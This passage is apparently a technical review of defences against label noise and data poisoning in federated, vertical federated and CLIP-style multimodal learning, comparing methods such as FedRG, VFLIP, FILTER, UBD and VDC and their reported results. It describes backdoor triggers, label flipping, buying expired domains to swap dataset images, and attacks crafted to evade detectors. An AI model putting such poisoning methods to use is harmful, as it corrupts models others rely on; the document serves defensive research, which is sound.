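A hospital with 500 pneumonia X-rays and five of tuberculosis will train a model that does badly on tuberculosis, whether or not the five labels are right. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FedRG* that this makes loss an unreliable sign of a wrong label when clients have different class mixes. They instead check whether a record's label fits the position of its representation among the others.

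The clients first train an encoder together, without labels, to give altered copies of the same image similar vectors. Every vector has length 1, so each image corresponds to a point on a high-dimensional sphere.

Each client then divides its own points into clusters. It does this with a mixture of von Mises–Fisher distributions, which play the part of bell curves on a sphere, plus a uniform background for points that fit no cluster. For record i, the client computes the probability γ_{i,g} that the record belongs to cluster g. For each class c, it also computes the share β_{c,g} of that class's records that falls in cluster g, ignoring the background. If the record's label is y, its score is

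qᵢ = Σ_g β_{y,g} γ_{i,g},

and a low score suggests a wrong label.

Suppose a client has two clusters, one mostly of stop signs and one mostly of speed limit signs, and 10 percent of its records labelled "speed limit" fall in the stop-sign cluster and 90 percent in the other. An ordinary speed limit sign, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 of belonging to the two clusters, scores 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86. A stop sign wrongly labelled "speed limit", with the probabilities reversed, scores 0.14.

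The client again uses two bell curves to separate the scores into likely clean and likely noisy records. It trains on both groups with a loss function that tolerates some wrong labels. For the likely noisy records, it adds a second loss that uses an estimate of how often each true class receives each wrong label.

Wen and colleagues tested FedRG with ten clients that had very different class mixes and 40 percent wrong labels. When each client's wrong labels were drawn at random from its own classes, FedRG reached 59.99 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Plain averaging reached 34.20 percent, and FedCorr, which separates records by loss, reached 39.18 percent. The noise-tolerant loss function alone is a fairer comparison because FedRG also uses it, and it reached 55.01 percent. When each class was instead confused with one particular other class, the loss function alone fell to 45.50 percent and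 FedRG reached 61.52 percent. Some of that margin comes from the label-free pretraining and the second loss rather than from detection.

Other clients help only by training the encoder. The clusters and class shares stay on each device, so a client compares each record only with its own records for that class. If stop signs made up 35 percent of the client's "speed limit" records instead of 10 percent, a mislabelled stop sign would score 0.37 and an ordinary speed limit sign only 0.64, because the method would partly be comparing the bad records with one another.

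### Correcting labels with other clients' class directions

Gholami, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) provide the missing outside reference in *FedSIR*. They first look for clients with mostly correct labels and then use those clients' classes to correct labels elsewhere.

Every client briefly trains the same pretrained network and collects the representations of each of its classes. It then finds each class's main direction v_c, the direction that best represents all the vectors in the class (the leading right singular vector of the matrix that contains them). In a clean client, different classes have clearly different directions, but wrong labels mix the classes and bring their directions closer together. To measure this closeness, the client computes |v_c · v_c′| for every pair of classes and sends the server only the average of these values and the average of their squares. The server uses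 these two numbers to divide the clients into a clean group and a noisy group.

The clean clients then send the server their main direction for each class, and the server combines these. The clean clients also send up to 12 residual directions per class, which capture how that class's records vary around the main direction. A noisy client runs each image through a model averaged from the clean clients and makes two guesses at the image's class. The first is the class whose main direction matches the image best, and the second is the class whose residual directions match it least. If the guesses agree, the client relabels the image with that class; otherwise it keeps the old label.

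The tests used CIFAR-10 and ten clients, three to five of them clean. In one setting, the clients had moderately different class mixes, three were clean, and the other seven had 90 percent random labels. FedSIR reached 83.15 percent accuracy, compared with 40.24 percent for plain averaging and 78.70 percent for dropping the noisy clients altogether. Ten clean clients would have reached 86.81 percent, so FedSIR recovered a little over half of the accuracy lost by dropping the noisy clients.

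The advantage was much smaller when the clients' class mixes differed most. In that setting, FedSIR reached 77.90 percent accuracy at the same noise level, compared with 76.91 percent for dropping the noisy clients. In a separate test at 90 percent noise, though, removing relabelling lowered accuracy from 84.51 to 80.00 percent.

### Wrong labels and deliberate poison

Kim and colleagues list adversarial attacks among the causes of wrong labels, but they create artificial errors with random or fixed label changes, as do the FedRG and FedSIR experiments. These changes resemble the mistakes of careless annotators more than the work of an attacker trying to evade detection.

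All three methods also run their checks on the client that holds the records, which is fine if the client is honest and wants better labels. A malicious client can skip the check. It can also report a false training accuracy to FedRN's server and become another client's trusted neighbour. It may not even need to lie, because a network learns a trigger easily and will probably have high training accuracy on poisoned data. These methods are therefore better suited to an honest client whose data someone else has poisoned, such as a hospital that bought images from a compromised supplier. For malicious clients, the check would have to run somewhere they can't interfere with it, such as the secure enclaves in CrowdGuard.

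For an honest client, these methods are most promising against dirty-label poison. Suppose the client's data contains stop signs with stickers, labelled "speed limit". Its own model may have learned the trigger and give these images a low loss. A neighbour's model that was not trained on the trigger should still classify them as stop signs, so the loss is high and FedRN leaves the records out. FedSIR could do better by changing the labels back to "stop", which would teach the model to ignore the sticker. The FedRG tests that switch labels from each class to one other class are the most similar to this attack, because an attacker also changes labels to a chosen class. Gholami and colleagues tested only random errors and leave other patterns to future work.

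The neighbour's model has to be free of the backdoor, though, and in federated learning all clients train from the same global model. FedRN starts with unfiltered federated averaging, which lasts 100 rounds in the CIFAR-10 experiments. A backdoor that entered the global model during those rounds would reach every client's next model, and the neighbours' models would also predict the poisoned label. They could also learn the trigger when FedRN adapts their final layers to the suspect client's data. FedSIR's clean clients also start each round from a global model that includes the noisy clients' updates. FedRG's encoder is less exposed because wrong labels can't affect its pretraining, but altered images still can.

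Another difficulty is that FedSIR may miss small amounts of poison. Suppose 2 percent of a class is poisoned and those records lie 60 degrees from the clean ones. If all the vectors have the same length, the class's main direction turns by only about half a degree. FedSIR would probably put such a client in the clean group, and it never relabels the records of clients in that group. The poisoned records would then go unchecked, even though each one is far from the clean records.

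Missing a few wrong labels also does little harm in ordinary label-noise work, where the aim is good test accuracy. But a backdoor can survive such misses, so the gains reported for FedRN, FedRG and FedSIR are weak evidence about attack success rates.

Clean-label poison is even harder to detect because the label is right. An image of a bird with a trigger, labelled "bird", should have a low loss under a neighbour's model and lie close to other birds. The altered bird images that Turner and colleagues used are less clear-cut, because they might well have a high loss under a neighbour's model. But so would a clean image of a bird half hidden by leaves, so a client that removed every high-loss image would lose many clean ones.

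### A test on poisoned data

*TriGuard-FL* (2026) applies a related method to deliberate poisoning. Each client sends the server the mean and covariance of its representations with some random noise added, and the server averages these into one reference with mean μ and covariance Σ. The client then computes

d(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

for every representation z and drops records above a limit. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a departure as larger if records normally vary little in that direction. Two further parts of the system work on whole clients. One measures how far each client's distribution lies from the reference, and the other corrects the model updates of the least trusted clients.

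In the main CIFAR-10 tests, 50 of 100 clients were malicious and had poisoned half of their records. With different class mixes across clients, accuracy under attack was as follows:

| Attack | No defence | Best competing defence | *TriGuard-FL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly perturbed images | 70.26% | 74.27% | 84.65% |
| Backdoor spread over several clients | 46.80% | 52.40% | 63.23% |
| Flipped labels | 71.56% | 79.58% | 86.25% |

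Scoring records accounts for only part of the large improvement in accuracy. Against perturbed images, the record filter alone raised accuracy from 70.26 to 75.08 percent. Adding the client scores raised it to 79.39 percent, and correcting the updates produced the rest of the improvement.

Another reason to doubt that the filter finds flipped labels is that the reference is a single average over all classes, and the distance from it depends on the image but not on its label. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" is as far from the reference as it would be with the right label. The client scores and corrected updates may explain much of the gain in that test. For the backdoor, the table gives accuracy but not attack success rate, so it doesn't show how often the trigger still worked.

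The reported detection figures are inconclusive because they contradict each other. The study reports a score of 0.91 for correctly flagged records divided by all records that are either flagged or poisoned. It also reports that the share of clean records wrongly discarded is 0.78. If a quarter of all records are poisoned, as in the main tests, discarding 78 percent of the clean ones would keep the first score at or below 0.30.

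The simulated attackers also ran the filter on their own poisoned data as instructed, which a real attacker would not have to do. *TriGuard-FL* leaves attackers who adapt to its defence for future work.

### What shared averages and models reveal

A class average can reveal a single record. If a hospital has only one tuberculosis X-ray, its "average" for tuberculosis is that X-ray's representation. Larger classes can leak through repeated reports. Suppose the hospital sends the average m₂₀ of 20 X-rays one day and the average m₂₁ of 21 the next, using the same encoder. Anyone who sees both can compute

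21 m₂₁ − 20 m₂₀,

which is the representation of the new X-ray. This isn't the image itself, but someone with the encoder and a known patient's X-ray could check whether the two match. FedSIR's main directions have a similar weakness, since the main direction of a class with one record is simply the direction of that record.

| Method | What clients share beyond ordinary model updates | Who receives it |
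|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Training accuracy and class probabilities for a noise image; the chosen neighbours' whole models | The server; the client under examination gets the models |
| Wen and colleagues | Nothing for the record check | Nobody |
| Gholami and colleagues | Two summary numbers; clean clients also share class directions | The server; noisy clients get the combined directions |
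| *TriGuard-FL* | Noisy mean and covariance; a trust score | The server; all clients get the combined mean and covariance |

Adding noise, as *TriGuard-FL* does, makes it harder to recover a record but also makes the reference less precise. Small datasets need the protection most because individual records stand out in them. In the paper's tests of several noise levels, too much noise made the defence less effective, but those tests measured accuracy, not how much an attacker could recover.

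Kim and colleagues say that FedRN doesn't compromise privacy, because it uses copies of models that the server already has. The server does already have them, but FedRN also sends one client's model to another, which ordinary federated averaging doesn't do and CrowdGuard does only inside enclaves. The similarity score leaks less, but it is designed to show which clients have similar class mixes, so the server learns which hospitals see similar patients.

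FedRG has clients share the least information, so a client can't check its representation of a class against other clients' representations. If an attacker supplied most of a client's "speed limit" images, comparison with the other clients' averages would reveal the problem, but FedRG doesn't collect those averages.

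## Comparing parties that hold different features of the same record

When a bank and an online shop have the same customers, each customer's record at one can be checked against their record at the other, which isn't possible for hospitals with different patients. The bank's vector and the shop's vector describe different things, so the check has to predict one from the other instead of comparing them directly.

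### How the parties share one model

In vertical federated learning, a server or one of the parties holds the labels, such as whether each customer repaid a loan. Every other party runs an encoder on its own features and sends the resulting vector to the server. The server joins the vectors end to end and classifies the result with another network, called the top model. During training, the server also sends each party the gradient for updating its encoder.

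The parties have to send vectors again whenever the model is used, so a malicious party can plant a backdoor during training and later submit the trigger itself. It can't change the labels on the server, so in most attacks it adds the trigger to training records that already have the label it wants, such as "repaid". Once the model is in use, it adds the trigger to the records of customers whom the model would otherwise classify as likely to default.

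The attacker has to know or guess some labels to pick those training records. In *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) consider this unrealistic, because the party with the labels need not reveal even the number of classes. They also point out that the server can't easily expel a suspected party. The top model needs a vector from every party, so removing one usually means rebuilding the system.

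### Predicting one party's vector from another's

The bank's encoder might produce 64 numbers about payments and the shop's 32 numbers about purchases, so their cosine similarity would be undefined. If both produced 32, the similarity would still be meaningless, because the first number might reflect income at the bank and returned parcels at the shop. Hospitals can avoid this problem by using the same encoder, but a bank and a shop can't because their inputs differ.

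Suppose each vector is a single number. The bank's number runs from 1 to 5, the shop's from 10 to 50, and across the training customers the shop's number is about ten times the bank's. A customer with a 2 at the bank and a 48 at the shop isn't unusual in either dataset. But the bank's number predicts 20 at the shop, and the error of 28 shows that the pair doesn't follow the pattern in the training data.

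Cho, Han and colleagues (2024), in *VFLIP*, make such predictions with a masked autoencoder, a neural network that fills in missing parts of its input. The server trains it on the vectors that it received in the last pass over the training data, including any poisoned ones. Training alternates between two tasks:

- "N−1 to 1" hides one party's vector and predicts it from all the others.
- "1 to 1" shows the network only one party's vector and predicts that of one other party.

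In both tasks, only the error on the predicted vector counts. The second task mattered more. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, an autoencoder trained only on "N−1 to 1" reduced the whole system's accuracy to between 25 and 41 percent, while training only on "1 to 1" kept it above 71 percent. This is probably because VFLIP's scores come from single-party predictions, which the first task doesn't cover.

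### Scores, votes and rebuilt vectors

Let hᵢ be party i's vector and ĥⱼ→ᵢ the prediction of it from party j's vector alone. The score is the distance between them:

sⱼ→ᵢ = ‖ĥⱼ→ᵢ − hᵢ‖

A score above party i's threshold, which VFLIP derives from the scores of the training vectors, counts as one vote against party i. VFLIP rejects a vector when the votes against it exceed half the number of parties.

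The vote is necessary because a high score doesn't show which of the two vectors is wrong. Suppose a bank, a shop, a phone company and an insurer share a model, the shop submits a trigger, and every threshold is 5. The scores might look like this:

| Predicted from | Bank | Shop | Phone company | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | – | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Shop | 8 | – | 7 | 8 |
| Phone company | 2 | 9 | – | 2 |
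| Insurer | 3 | 8 | 2 | – |
| Votes against | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The shop's false vector leads to bad predictions for everyone else, so each honest party also receives one vote against it. Only the shop receives more than two, so VFLIP rejects its vector.

VFLIP then blanks out the shop's vector, feeds the other three to the autoencoder and passes all four rebuilt vectors to the top model. The customer still gets a prediction, with the shop's vector now estimated from those of the bank, the phone company and the insurer. VFLIP rebuilds the vectors even when it has rejected none of them. Cho and colleagues say this step weakens triggers too faint for the vote to detect, but it also makes every clean customer's prediction depend on how well the autoencoder rebuilds the vectors.

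The voting rule is strict when there are few parties. With four parties, all three others must vote against a vector to reject it. With eight parties, three of them malicious, rejection takes five votes, so all five honest parties must agree unless an attacker's vector happens to add a vote. With two parties, a vector can receive at most one vote, but rejection takes more than one, so VFLIP can never reject anything, and a bank and a shop on their own would need a different rule.

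VFLIP learns from training vectors, but it screens inputs at inference time. It does not remove any training records, and the backdoor stays in the top model.

### How well VFLIP works

Cho and colleagues tested VFLIP on three datasets of photographs, one of combined image and text features (NUS-WIDE), and one of bank marketing records. They split each record's features among either four parties, including one attacker, or eight parties, including three attackers. They tested two attacks, one that altered the attacker's own data and another, VILLAIN, that added a pattern directly to the attacker's vectors.

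VFLIP reportedly reduced the mean attack success rate from 84.4 to 7.57 percent. Defences designed for ordinary neural networks, such as pruning suspicious neurons, mostly failed. With three attackers, the average success rate against VFLIP ranged from 3 percent on Imagenette to 17 percent on the bank records. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by about 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points with four parties and 2.6 to 3.9 points with eight.

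VFLIP was also tested against an attacker who knows how it works. In the last training pass, which supplies the autoencoder's training data, the attacker also adds the trigger to some records with other labels. The autoencoder then learns that the trigger can accompany any kind of customer, so the scores fall. But the top model learns the same thing, which weakens the link between the trigger and the label the attacker wants. As the attacker did this more often, the attack's success rate against VFLIP rose only slightly, while its success rate without any defence dropped sharply. This is good evidence that VFLIP resists this way of corrupting the autoencoder, though other informed attacks may exist.

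Later tests by other groups were much less favourable. In *ProtoGuard-SL*, Shui, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested VFLIP in a similar arrangement of four parties, one of them an attacker. VFLIP left attack success rates of 27 to 39 percent and reduced accuracy by 5 to 15 points. Shui, Jin and colleagues were promoting a competing defence, so they had less reason to tune VFLIP carefully.

Zhao and colleagues had no defence of their own to promote. They built a benchmark from five datasets whose features divide naturally among parties, and ran nine attacks on each. The table gives averages over all attacks and all possible target classes, without and with VFLIP:

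| Dataset | Parties | Classes | Accuracy | Attack success rate | 100% ÷ classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 16 | 4 | 63.73 → 18.73% | 37.33 → 30.56% | 25.0% |
| KUHAR | 2 | 18 | 62.81 → 0.31% | 20.48 → 6.18% | 5.6% |
| PTB-XL | 3 | 5 | 41.86 → 5.12% | 49.48 → 24.44% | 20.0% |
| Vehicle | 2 | 3 | 83.70 → 22.44% | 73.68 → 33.62% | 33.3% |
| NUS-WIDE | 5 | 2 | 78.08 → 41.94% | 82.80 → 50.00% | 50.0% |

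The last column, which isn't part of the benchmark, helps interpret the success rates. If a model gave every input the same answer, an attack on it would succeed 100 percent of the time when the attacker wanted that answer and never otherwise. Averaged over the target classes, the success rate would be 100 percent divided by the number of classes. VFLIP's results are close to that figure on most datasets, so VFLIP seems to have stopped the attacks largely by making the model ignore its inputs.

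It isn't clear why the results differ so much. In Cho and colleagues' photograph experiments, each party held a piece of the same picture, and neighbouring pieces are probably easier to predict from one another than data from separate organisations. That can't be the whole explanation, because VFLIP kept about 80 percent accuracy on NUS-WIDE in the original tests, though those tests used different classes and a different number of parties. Two of the benchmark's datasets also have only two parties, and with two parties the published voting rule can't reject anything. For those datasets, either the benchmark used a modified rule or the accuracy was lost when the autoencoder rebuilt the vectors.

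### Can prediction find poisoned training records?

A server could also apply this kind of prediction to the training records. Whether it would find the poisoned ones depends on how many there are.

Consider the training customers who repaid their loans, and suppose that the shop has added a trigger of size δ to a share p of their vectors. A predictor that has only the bank's vector can't tell which ones. If it minimises the squared error, it predicts the average, which lies pδ away from a normal vector. Apart from the ordinary error of any prediction,

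- a clean record has an error of pδ, and
- a poisoned record has an error of (1 − p)δ.

When 10 percent of the records are poisoned, the poisoned records have nine times the error of the clean ones. At 50 percent the errors are equal, and above that the clean records look more suspicious.

Once the model is in use, the attacker adds the trigger to the record of a customer who looks likely to default. The training data never paired the trigger with such a customer, so the predictor predicts a normal vector and the error is the full δ, whatever p was. This may be why VFLIP's results stayed stable when Cho and colleagues increased the amount of poison from 10 to 90 percent.

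VFedAD, an earlier method, uses prediction across parties to look for poisoned records. According to the survey *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability* (2024), it learns its representations through this prediction and through contrastive learning, which draws matching vectors together and pushes others apart. *A GAN-based data poisoning framework against anomaly detection in vertical federated learning* (2024) describes a simpler, related method in which an autoencoder on the server tries to reproduce the vectors it receives, and the server filters out those with large reconstruction errors. In principle, this catches unusual vectors but is more likely to miss a vector that is normal in itself and only fails to match the other parties' data.

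### Filtering records late in training

Most of the more recent defences that act on the training data don't compare parties. *FILTER* (Hu, Chen and Wang, 2026) trains a clean top model even though some of the data is poisoned. It starts late, at epoch 85 of 100 in the experiments (an epoch is one pass over the data), because an attacker may begin poisoning at any time.

The first of its two filters compares vectors from the same party with the same label. Two customers who repaid their loans will normally have somewhat different vectors at the shop. An attacker that replaces the real vectors with a fixed trigger sends nearly identical vectors, even if it adds a little noise. The server groups vectors that are extremely close together and gives the largest group from each party random labels, so the top model can't associate the trigger with one class.

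The second filter is for triggers that the attacker adds to genuine vectors, which remain different from one another. A backdoored model learns poisoned records very thoroughly, so late in training their loss is unusually low. The server therefore starts a second top model from scratch and trains it on the 15 percent of each batch with the highest loss under the first model, which should contain little poison. After that, it chooses the second model's training records by the score

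L₁ / |L₁ − L₂|,

where L₁ and L₂ are the record's losses under the first and second models. A clean record might have losses of 0.05 and 0.15, which gives a score of 0.5. A poisoned one might have losses of 0.01 and 2.0, because only the first model has learned the trigger, and a score of 0.005. The server keeps the records with the highest scores and gradually raises the share it keeps to 90 percent. In the final epochs, it also trains the second model on the lowest-scoring 10 percent with shuffled labels, to erase whatever it has learned of the trigger. The second model then replaces the first.

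FILTER needs no clean reference data, but the first model must have learned the backdoor, since otherwise the two losses wouldn't differ. An attacker might therefore wait until the defence has started. When Hu and colleagues let the attack begin at epoch 90, the attack's success rate stayed low, and starting so late made the attack itself less effective.

In the main tests, two parties each held half of the features, and 3 percent of the samples were poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the FILTER defense reduced the VILLAIN attack's success rate from 91.0 to 10.5 percent, while accuracy fell from 72.3 to 70.7 percent. The success rate of an attack that replaced whole vectors fell from 94.0 to 0.2 percent. With four or eight parties, most success rates under FILTER were also below 20 percent.

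The defence did worst against BadVFL, which poisons the attacker's images instead of its vectors. With the defence, BadVFL's success rate was 23.3 percent on CIFAR-10, 32.3 percent on CINIC-10 (a larger set of similar images) and 27.3 percent on handwritten digits, where it was only 45.9 percent without a defence. Hu and colleagues explain that the second model's first training records are clean only if poisoned records have low losses, which is less true when an attack works poorly.

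The two filters do different jobs. Without the first, the attack that replaces whole vectors succeeded 84.9 percent of the time on CIFAR-10. Without the final training on shuffled labels, VILLAIN succeeded 55.1 percent of the time, so the loss score alone let through enough poison for the backdoor to work.

The bank marketing results are weaker evidence for FILTER than they appear. FILTER reduced the success rate of every attack to zero with an accuracy of about 88.1 percent, but unrelated defences, such as sending the parties fake gradients, reached almost exactly the same two numbers against some attacks. That would happen if all these models predicted "no", the most common label in this dataset, for nearly every customer.

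### Finding the target class after training

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning*, wait until training is over. Their method, UBD, requires the server to have stored all the training vectors and to own a set of clean records, equal to 5 percent of the training data in the experiments. It examines each class in turn:

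1. It keeps the training records that have the class's label and that the top model also assigns to that class. Poisoned records should pass this test, since the model has learned the trigger.
2. It divides the joined vectors of these records into two clusters and treats the smaller cluster as poisoned.
3. It subtracts the average vector of the class's clean records from the average of the smaller cluster. The difference is an estimate of the trigger.
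4. It adds this estimate to clean records from the other classes and counts how often the top model now assigns them to the class under examination.

The class with the highest count is the suspected target. UBD then retrains only the top model so that it correctly labels records with the estimated trigger and stays accurate on clean records.

UBD's first steps resemble activation clustering, but it doesn't delete the suspicious cluster, because the cluster is often wrong. The next table gives the clustering's poison recall and clean false-positive rate, and the attack success rate before and after the repair. In the LRB attack, the malicious party swaps the vectors and gradients of some records with those of records that have the target label.

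| Dataset | Attack | Recall | False positives | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LRB | 89.33% | 9.48% | 94.10 → 1.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | VILLAIN | 100% | 0% | 99.82 → 1.35% |
| NUS-WIDE | LRB | 69.59% | 45.71% | 95.88 → 4.90% |
| NUS-WIDE | VILLAIN | 100% | 0% | 99.99 → 2.22% |
| CINIC-10 | LRB | 60.34% | 39.81% | 88.20 → 10.84% |
| CINIC-10 | VILLAIN | 53.10% | 44.49% | 99.93 → 5.74% |
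| Imagenette | LRB | 91.01% | 1.56% | 93.85 → 0% |
| Imagenette | VILLAIN | 100% | 0% | 99.98 → 0% |

On CINIC-10, deleting the smaller cluster would have removed over a third of the clean records that UBD examined and left at least 40 percent of the poison. The repair still worked most of the time, probably because it uses only the cluster's average and doesn't need to classify each record correctly. It reduced accuracy only slightly, by at most 3.5 points, on CINIC-10 under VILLAIN.

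In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, however, UBD hardly reduced the attacks' success rate. The average over the nine attacks fell from 73.68 to 72.05 percent on Vehicle and from 37.33 to 36.25 percent on Satellite, and rose slightly on KUHAR and PTB-XL. The largest improvement was on NUS-WIDE, from 82.80 to 72.46 percent. Accuracy fell much less than with VFLIP, though it still dropped by 12 points on KUHAR.

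UBD's original tests used two parties and two attacks, which the researchers had tuned to be as strong as possible. Many of the benchmark's attacks are weaker, so their triggers may be harder to estimate. UBD also assumes that there is only one target class and that the poisoned samples form the smaller cluster.

### Removing training records by their similarity to each class

ProtoGuard-SL, the defence that Shui and colleagues compared with VFLIP, removes training records. The server computes a prototype for every class, using the median of each coordinate because a few poisoned records can't move a median far. It then computes each record's cosine similarity to every prototype and compares these similarities with the typical ones for the record's label.

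Suppose a typical "repaid" record has a similarity of 0.9 to the "repaid" prototype and 0.2 to the "defaulted" one. A record labelled "repaid" with similarities of 0.7 and 0.6 gets a score of

√( (0.7 − 0.9)² + (0.6 − 0.2)² ) = 0.45.

A poisoned sample is still closer to the prototype of its own class, but its relation to the other class is unusual. Leaving out the similarities to other classes raised attack success rates on CIFAR-10 from 3–6 percent to 21–36 percent.

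Across three datasets and three attacks, ProtoGuard-SL reduced the attacks' success rate from about 90 percent or more to between 3 and 8 percent, without lowering accuracy. It did so by discarding about half of every class, including classes with no poison. When it discarded 30 percent instead, the attacks still succeeded 46 to 69 percent of the time.

This is surprising, because only 5 percent of the data was poisoned. If the poisoned records had the highest scores, removing 30 percent should have been more than enough. Perhaps the 5 percent refers to the whole training set and all the poison was in one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, where it would make up about half of the records. But then the class's median would no longer be a reliable prototype. It is also odd that accuracy was lower when the method kept more of the data. No independent group appears to have tested ProtoGuard-SL yet.

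*SecureSplit* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also transforms the vectors to make small differences between clean and poisoned ones easier to detect. It reports good results on four image datasets against five attacks.

### What each method compares

Of the four defences with detailed results, only VFLIP checks one party's data against another's:

| Method | What it compares | When it acts | What the server needs |
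|---|---|---|---|
| VFLIP | A party's vector with predictions from each other party | When the model is in use | Vectors from the last training epoch; at least three parties |
| FILTER | Vectors from one party with the same label; losses under two top models | Late in training | Labels; a first model that has already learned the backdoor |
| UBD | Joined vectors with the same label; their average with that of clean records | After training | Stored vectors and labels; a small clean dataset |
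| ProtoGuard-SL | A joined vector with the prototypes of all classes | During training | Labels; mostly clean records in every class |

The other three work on vectors that the server could also have computed from a single pooled dataset. They make only limited use of having several parties. For example, FILTER searches each party's vectors separately for near-copies.

Comparing parties may still be worth pursuing for training data, because successful attacks seem to leave clear traces. Zhao and colleagues measured how far poisoned vectors lie from the distribution of clean ones. When an attack worked well, a randomly chosen poisoned vector was almost always farther from that distribution than a randomly chosen clean one. For attacks that succeeded less than 20 percent of the time, this was true in only about 60 to 70 percent of such pairs. A real server would have to make the same measurement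 without knowing which vectors are clean.

Better detection of poisoned training records also wouldn't stop every attack. In *Is the Trigger Essential?*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that the defences they tested had little effect on an attack without a trigger.

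## Comparing the image and the text of the same record

A photograph and its caption describe the same thing, so a detector can check one against the other. Public models already map images and text into one vector space, so the detector can measure the cosine similarity between the two. To compare a bank's records with an online shop's, it would need a predictor trained on the suspect data itself.

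The best-known of these models is OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which has an image encoder and a text encoder. During training, it computes the similarity of every image to every caption in a batch of N captioned images. Training raises the N similarities between an image and its own caption and lowers the other N² − N. Afterwards, the encoders place a photograph of a dog on a beach near the caption "a dog on a beach" and far from "a plate of pasta". The model can also classify an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a banana" and choosing the closest.

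CLIP models learn from web data, and a very small amount of poisoned data can mislead them. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) paired captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes. The 125 false pairs made up 0.08 percent of the data they used to fine-tune CLIP. Afterwards, image searches using new captions about sheep returned an aeroplane among the top five results 86.4 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for randomly chosen captions.

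The caption is a separate source only if the attacker doesn't control both the image and the caption. Curators of web datasets typically keep only links to the images, so an attacker who buys an expired domain can replace the images it hosted. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which buying expired domains for 10 dollars was enough to poison 0.01 percent of such a dataset. An attacker who replaces images this way can choose which captions to exploit but can't rewrite them, whereas someone who publishes a new page writes the caption too.

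### Measuring whether a caption fits its image

The most direct check, known as CLIPScore filtering, computes the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the caption's vector and removes the pairs with the lowest values. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested it on 19 attack configurations. It removed 99.68 percent of the poison in the attack by Yang and colleagues and 97.40 percent in a backdoor attack that pastes a small patch onto images and gives them the target's caption. Both attacks create pairs in which the image and caption visibly don't match.

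Filtering by CLIPScore caught none of the poisoned pairs from Shadowcast, an attack that teaches a model to mistake one concept for another while keeping each pair plausible. The image and text in a typical Shadowcast pair matched slightly less well than in a typical clean pair, but clean pairs vary a lot. If the similarities of clean pairs mostly range from 0.20 to 0.35 and a poisoned pair has 0.26, any threshold high enough to catch it would also remove many clean pairs with loosely written captions. In a separate test of five attacks, a threshold that flagged 5 percent of clean pairs caught 2 percent of Shadowcast's poisoned pairs and no more than 13 percent of the poisoned pairs from any one attack.

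### Asking questions about the image

A single similarity value combines everything in the image and the text. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *VDC*, ask specific questions instead. Their method, Versatile Data Cleanser, has three steps:

1. A language model writes questions that should have predictable answers if the label is right. For "airplane", one question is whether the object in the image is designed for flying. Some general questions, such as a request for a brief description, come from a fixed list.
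2. A multimodal language model, which can read images, answers the questions without seeing the label.
3. The method checks the answers. It looks for "yes" or "no" in the specific ones and has a language model judge the general ones.

The score is the share of answers that fit the label, and VDC removes a record if its score is below 0.5. For example, if a stop sign with a sticker is labelled "speed limit" and only one of six answers fits, the score is 0.17 and VDC removes the record. The sticker makes little difference because the multimodal model has never trained on the suspect data and still recognises a stop sign.

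On CIFAR-10 with 9 percent of the images poisoned, VDC detected an average of 99.91 percent of the poisoned images across six attacks and wrongly flagged 2.75 percent of the clean ones. After Zhu and colleagues retrained on the remaining images, the average attack success rate fell from 98 percent to 1.63 percent. They acknowledge that the method does not suit clean-label attacks, because the answers about a poisoned image would still match its label.

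VDC did much worse in the TraceGuard comparison. Its mean recall was 46.90 percent, and it removed 23.04 percent of the clean records. It found 98.40 percent of the patch-backdoor poison but only 14 percent of the Shadowcast poison. The false-positive rate is probably high because a web caption may mention a place, a date or a person that nobody could identify from the picture, whereas a label such as "airplane" leads to questions with clear answers.

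### Looking for isolated images

Huang and colleagues first train a CLIP model on the suspect data, including the poisoned samples. They found that the model places images with the trigger close together and far from everything else. To detect poisoned images, they look for this isolation in random batches of about 1,000 images. If 0.01 percent of the data is poisoned, a poisoned image usually shares its batch only with clean images, which are all far from it.

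To measure isolation, let k-dist(q) be the distance from image q to its k-th nearest neighbour. One of their scores is a simplified version of the local outlier factor, which Zhang and colleagues applied to clients:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o), summed over the k nearest neighbours o.

If q's distance is 0.6 and each neighbour's is 0.2, the score is 3. An image in an evenly spaced region scores about 1, even if the whole region is sparse. The detector compares images with images, so the captions matter only because they helped to train the encoder.

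For the patch backdoor, the score had an AUC of 99.86 percent with one type of image encoder. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The dataset had 2.3 million pairs, about 230 of them poisoned, so on average about 3,200 clean images scored higher than a given poisoned one. Removing the highest-scoring 1 percent of pairs stopped this attack. Removing 10 percent using a related score reduced the success rates of most of the attacks tested to below 1 percent, with little loss of accuracy.

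The detector itself takes 15 minutes on four large graphics processors, but training the CLIP model that it needs takes about 100 processor-hours.

Li and colleagues got a very different result. In their comparison, the detector found only 4.80 percent of the patch-backdoor poison and 7.41 percent of the poison on average. They don't explain the difference. Their corpus for the patch attack had only 100,000 pairs, which may matter because the method depends on what an encoder learns from the suspect data.

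### What an effective attack needs

An attacker who knows how a detector works can try to craft poison that it misses. Li and colleagues therefore looked for traces that the attacker can't remove without weakening the attack. To change a model that also learns from 100,000 clean pairs, a few hundred poisoned pairs must push it in the same direction, so they should have something in common.

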